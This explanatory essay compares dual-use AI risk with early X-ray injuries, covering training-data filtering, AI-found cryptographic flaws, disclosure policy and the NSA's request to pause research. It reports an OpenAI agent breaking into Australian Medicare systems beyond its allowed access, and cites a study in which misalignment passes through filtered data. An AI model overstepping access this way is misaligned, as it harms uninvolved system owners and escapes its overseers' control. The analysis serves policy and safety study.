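In a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using an automatic filter to remove biology text that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

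They then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers added the protection after training. This result suggests that having a copy of the weights does not always make it easy to restore what a developer removed.

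However, when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it because they could still read and reason about it. The models were also small by current standards, and an attacker with more text and more computing power might get further than the researchers did.

Filtering the training data would probably work less well for preventing hacking. A developer can remove documents about dangerous pathogens and keep most of biology, but removing the programming skills used to write exploits would also ruin the model for the programming work its developer wants to sell.

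A filter also cannot catch everything that a model picks up from its training data. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. Researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, which means that harmless-looking data can carry a harmful trait. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because it concerns a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge.

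O'Brien and colleagues could build their filter because experts already knew which parts of biology were dangerous, but a developer cannot filter out a hazard that nobody has thought of.

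## Harm that depends on someone's aims, and knowledge that helps attackers

Once Robert Kienböck had shown that X-rays caused burns, spreading the news made people safer. A doctor who read it could step back from the tube, and hardly anybody could use it to hurt someone. News of a software flaw, however, reaches both the people who will repair the flaw and the people who want to exploit it. The X-ray precedent is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers should publish.

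### Accident and misuse

Early X-ray injuries were nearly all accidents. Operators did not know what the rays could do, and they injured themselves and their patients. An X-ray tube would have made a poor weapon. With the 1896 machine that Gerrit Kemerink tested, an attacker would have had to keep a victim's hand in the beam for about 40 hours (27 exposures of 90 minutes each) to redden the skin. Later tubes were much stronger, but the victim still had to stay close to one.

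An exploit does no damage until someone runs it against a computer, so the harm from misuse depends on who has the exploit and what they want. Warnings can also help attackers. An X-ray operator who learned that the rays were burning his hands had good reason to use lead, but a criminal who learns of a software flaw has a reason to attack. An attacker who reads about a defence can also look for a way around it, whereas lead stops X-rays however many people have read about it.

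Some X-ray harm came from sellers' commercial interests rather than from ignorance or malice. The dealers who told Charles Eller that he needed no lead screen did not want to injure him, but they had a machine to sell. Publishing the danger still helped in such cases, because buyers could learn what the sellers had left out.

### What counts as dual-use

People usually call a technology dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) object in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that this definition covers almost everything. They note that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, but that it would be strange to hold the manufacturers responsible.

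US export rules define dual-use items more narrowly, as those with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-related ones. An X-ray tube might qualify because armies used X-rays to find bullets in wounded soldiers, but that use is unrelated to why the tubes were dangerous.

Biologists more often use a definition from the US National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that somebody could divert directly or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis prefer this approach and suggest asking whether a technology has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

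That criterion covers both a shoe-shop fluoroscope and a stolen exploit. It may help a funding body decide which research to examine closely, but it is less useful for deciding what to publish, because a warning that makes careless people more careful can also help attackers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined dual-use models by what they can do. It listed helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful attacks on computers, and evading human control through deception, which does not require a user who means harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its focus on capabilities suits general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to classify.

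All the narrower definitions have trouble with unforeseen hazards. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want dual-use rules to cover research on powerful generative AI, partly because people may misuse it in ways nobody has anticipated. But a rule about what research could "reasonably" lead to depends on somebody imagining that result first.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked on software for designing medicines. As an exercise for a conference, they changed one of their models to favour toxicity and found that it could propose highly toxic molecules, though they didn't make any. They wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that they had not previously thought about how somebody might misuse their work.

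The drug-design researchers were a little like physicists with Crookes tubes, who also owned something hazardous without knowing it. But a tube gave off X-rays whatever its owner intended, while the drug-design model would have stayed harmless until somebody wanted poisons and had the means to make them. Publishing also carried a risk that Kienböck never faced, because the paper that warned other drug designers also showed anyone with worse intentions that such a model could help them.

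### An attack on a system that nobody was using

In cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data, the right decision about publishing an attack depends heavily on who already relies on the broken system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that it has reached the real website. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if engineers can build them large enough.

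Experts had reviewed the cryptographic scheme HAWK for two years before a researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, with roughly $100,000 of model usage. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it.

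The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. Cryptographers had thought that recovering a key for the smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ units of work. The attack needs about 2³⁸, which is 67 million times less. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

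Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). No deployed system used HAWK, so the paper put nobody's data at risk. Publishing worked much as it did with X-ray burns, because people learned of the danger before they depended on HAWK.

A second attack shows how hard it can be for defenders to check such findings. It targeted a version of AES, a cipher used worldwide, that had been weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Mythos Preview at first declined to try on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks. After a few encouraging messages, it found one that was 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, though still far too slow to use. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly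 a month to become confident that it was right.

Anthropic's researchers ended by asking what people should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. They thought academics, governments and companies should work out the answer together.

### Weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on

By then US officials had been privately discussing a version of that problem since the summer, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

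On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, urged the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, that while testing unreleased models their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

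OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected cryptographic methods, and said they would not publish how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the centre's Ollie Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

X-rays, like weaknesses in a cipher, existed before anyone noticed them. Undetected X-rays could still burn someone's hand, but a cipher weakness hurts nobody until someone finds it. Looking for X-rays could therefore only reveal a danger that was already acting on people, while looking for mathematical weaknesses can create a danger if an attacker learns the result.

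That seems to be why the NSA wanted the search to stop. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei mentions a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the results, and spies cannot steal a weakness from a company that has not found one.

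Accounts of what the companies did next differ slightly. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. The same day, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. According to details relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had held off since October, and Google had nearly stopped its work in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. It defends this kind of testing as good practice, but the companies could still have complied with a request they thought unwise.

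The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to the Reuters report. People doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI would need government security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and ordinary customers would be less able to use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.

### The case against slowing the research

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, treats disclosure and discovery separately, although the NSA's request combines them. She supports caution in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but she opposes slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also does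 not think anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories.

Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in encryption, though her argument does not depend on that interest.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, agrees that telling the companies to stop is unwise and would not work, but he is more critical of the secrecy about what they have already found. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak in public. He also thinks NIST, the US standards agency, should speak for the government on the subject instead of the NSA. The NSA reads other countries' messages, so it can have reasons to keep quiet about a weakness.

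The disagreement is largely about timing. If a hostile government could find the same weaknesses within weeks, a pause would mainly keep defenders from learning about them, but if it would need a year, a pause could give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems before anyone knows how to attack them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but many organisations will take longer. The evidence so far favours Goldwasser on at least one point, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other. But both had leading models, so their results are little help in estimating how soon a group with weaker ones would succeed.

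After the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing its old methods and choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems on which the new methods rely.

Organisations can also protect themselves without knowing what the weakness is. They can switch to a post-quantum method, just as early X-ray operators could stand behind lead without knowing how radiation damages cells. But a hospital that does not know which of its methods is weak cannot tell which system to replace first. Switching also does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, which may become readable later.

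### Open publication and restricted release

Röntgen published his discovery within weeks and took out no patent, so anyone with a suitable tube could use X-rays before anybody understood the risk. A patent would also have made the discovery public, but it might have let him choose who sold the equipment. In December 1895, however, he knew of no danger that would have justified imposing conditions.

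Röntgen's openness probably hastened both the injuries and their explanation. If only a dozen laboratories had worked with X-rays, fewer people would have been burned, but there would also have been fewer cases to compare.

Anthropic knew much more about Mythos Preview before releasing it. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, which helped attackers, as some people had feared, but are now a standard tool for protecting software. They are less confident about the period before defenders gain that advantage.

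In September 2026, OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest security abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restricting a model is separate from deciding when to publish the flaws it finds. For each serious flaw, Anthropic has a professional check the report and then tells the people who maintain the software. It promised to publish details of the flaws it had alluded to in April within 135 days of reporting them to the maintainers. In the meantime, it published only a hash of each document describing them, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had already written the document when it published the hash.

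Even repairing a flaw can help attackers find it. They can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed, and attack computers whose owners have not installed the update. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also turn such known flaws into exploits, so owners now have less time to update.

In June 2024, some policy researchers proposed a similar system for AI capabilities. AI developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous new capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies best able to prepare, before the public heard about them. For example, if an unreleased model could break into industrial control systems, its developer might help the government use it to find weak points in power stations before releasing it.

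A capability is harder to deal with than a flaw, because one repair does not remove it. When a model learns to write exploits, defenders have to strengthen every program it might attack. There is also no agreed definition of what developers should report. A definition that is too broad will bring the coordinator more reports than it can read, while one that is too narrow may miss a novel hazard. The private talks about cryptography broadly resembled this plan, but the NSA acted as coordinator without public rules. VandeHei compares its role to a secret regulatory regime.

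Biologists have dealt with such restrictions for longer. In 2012 researchers reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, and said the work would help protect public health. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the restrictions on publishing lasted only a few months, until the researchers revised their article, but a freeze on US federal funding continued until 2017.

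### Does secrecy delay the repairs?

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only while attackers fail to find it for themselves. Suppose that they have a chance q of finding it on any given day, and that the repair takes T days. The chance that they find it before the repair is

1 − (1 − q)^T

Publishing the flaw at once tells attackers immediately, but may also hurry the people responsible for fixing it. The table compares the two policies with invented numbers, assuming that publication cuts the time to repair from 135 days to 30:

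| Policy | Chance that attackers learn of the flaw before the repair | Average number of days they know of it before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, with a 0.1% daily chance of discovery | 13% | 9 |
| Secrecy, with a 1% daily chance of discovery | 74% | 61 |
| Immediate publication | 100% | 30 |

Secrecy is better than publication only when flaws are hard to find. As more people get models that can find flaws, q rises and the case for secrecy weakens. This comparison somewhat understates the case for secrecy, though, because publication informs every attacker at once, while an independent discovery may inform only one.

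The table also assumes that publication speeds up repairs, which is doubtful when the people making them are already overworked. In April, the owners of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By November, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. These counts come from the security firm VulnCheck, whose critical review Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

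This backlog is weaker evidence against secrecy than it looks. Maintainers knew about all 4,866 flaws, so secrecy did not stop them from starting work. Many of them are volunteers. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger.

While a flaw stays secret, however, other programmers cannot offer to repair it, and companies do not know to switch off the vulnerable program or put another barrier in front of it. The longer the backlog lasts, the more time attackers have to find the same flaws with their own models.

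Some of the delay comes before maintainers receive a report, because Anthropic has people check reports first to avoid swamping maintainers with poor ones. In a sample of 198 reports, the human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues say that they may eventually have to relax the checks. That would get reports out faster, but it would not give maintainers more time to deal with them. Extra money or help with writing repairs would probably do more.

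### The Medicare breach

Some AI harm involves neither a user with bad intentions nor an operator who has exposed himself to a danger. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software and websites, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached four government systems in all and, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), opened both public and non-public files.

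Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the agent was working on a health research task. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had been able to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, which suggests that it was training or testing the agent rather than running it for a customer.

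These facts explain how the agent got in, but not why it went beyond what an ordinary visitor may do. It probably did so because the portal held information relevant to the task and nothing in its training or instructions weighed heavily enough against taking it. If so, someone who only wanted an answer could have caused the break-in by giving the task to a system capable of it.

An X-ray tube has no task to pursue, so the beam that escaped from General Electric's televisions would have kept going through the same gap in the shielding until someone closed it. An AI agent that finds one route blocked may try another, because its training rewards finishing the job. Its developer therefore cannot rely on closing the gaps that earlier agents used. The people at risk also differ, since the Australian agency had not chosen to use the agent and had no reason to watch for it.

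The breach also shows how badly disclosure can work when nobody has planned for it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembles the dates from news reports and OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the systems | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers what happened | about 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
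| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber-intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI made its discovery only because it had begun reviewing old activity after another incident. In July, its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. In the Australian case, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

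For those weeks the portal's owners did not know that an outsider could run instructions on their server. It would have been sensible to delay publishing the details, because criminals could have used the same route, but delaying the warning to the owners protected nobody. When OpenAI did write to them, it sent five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.
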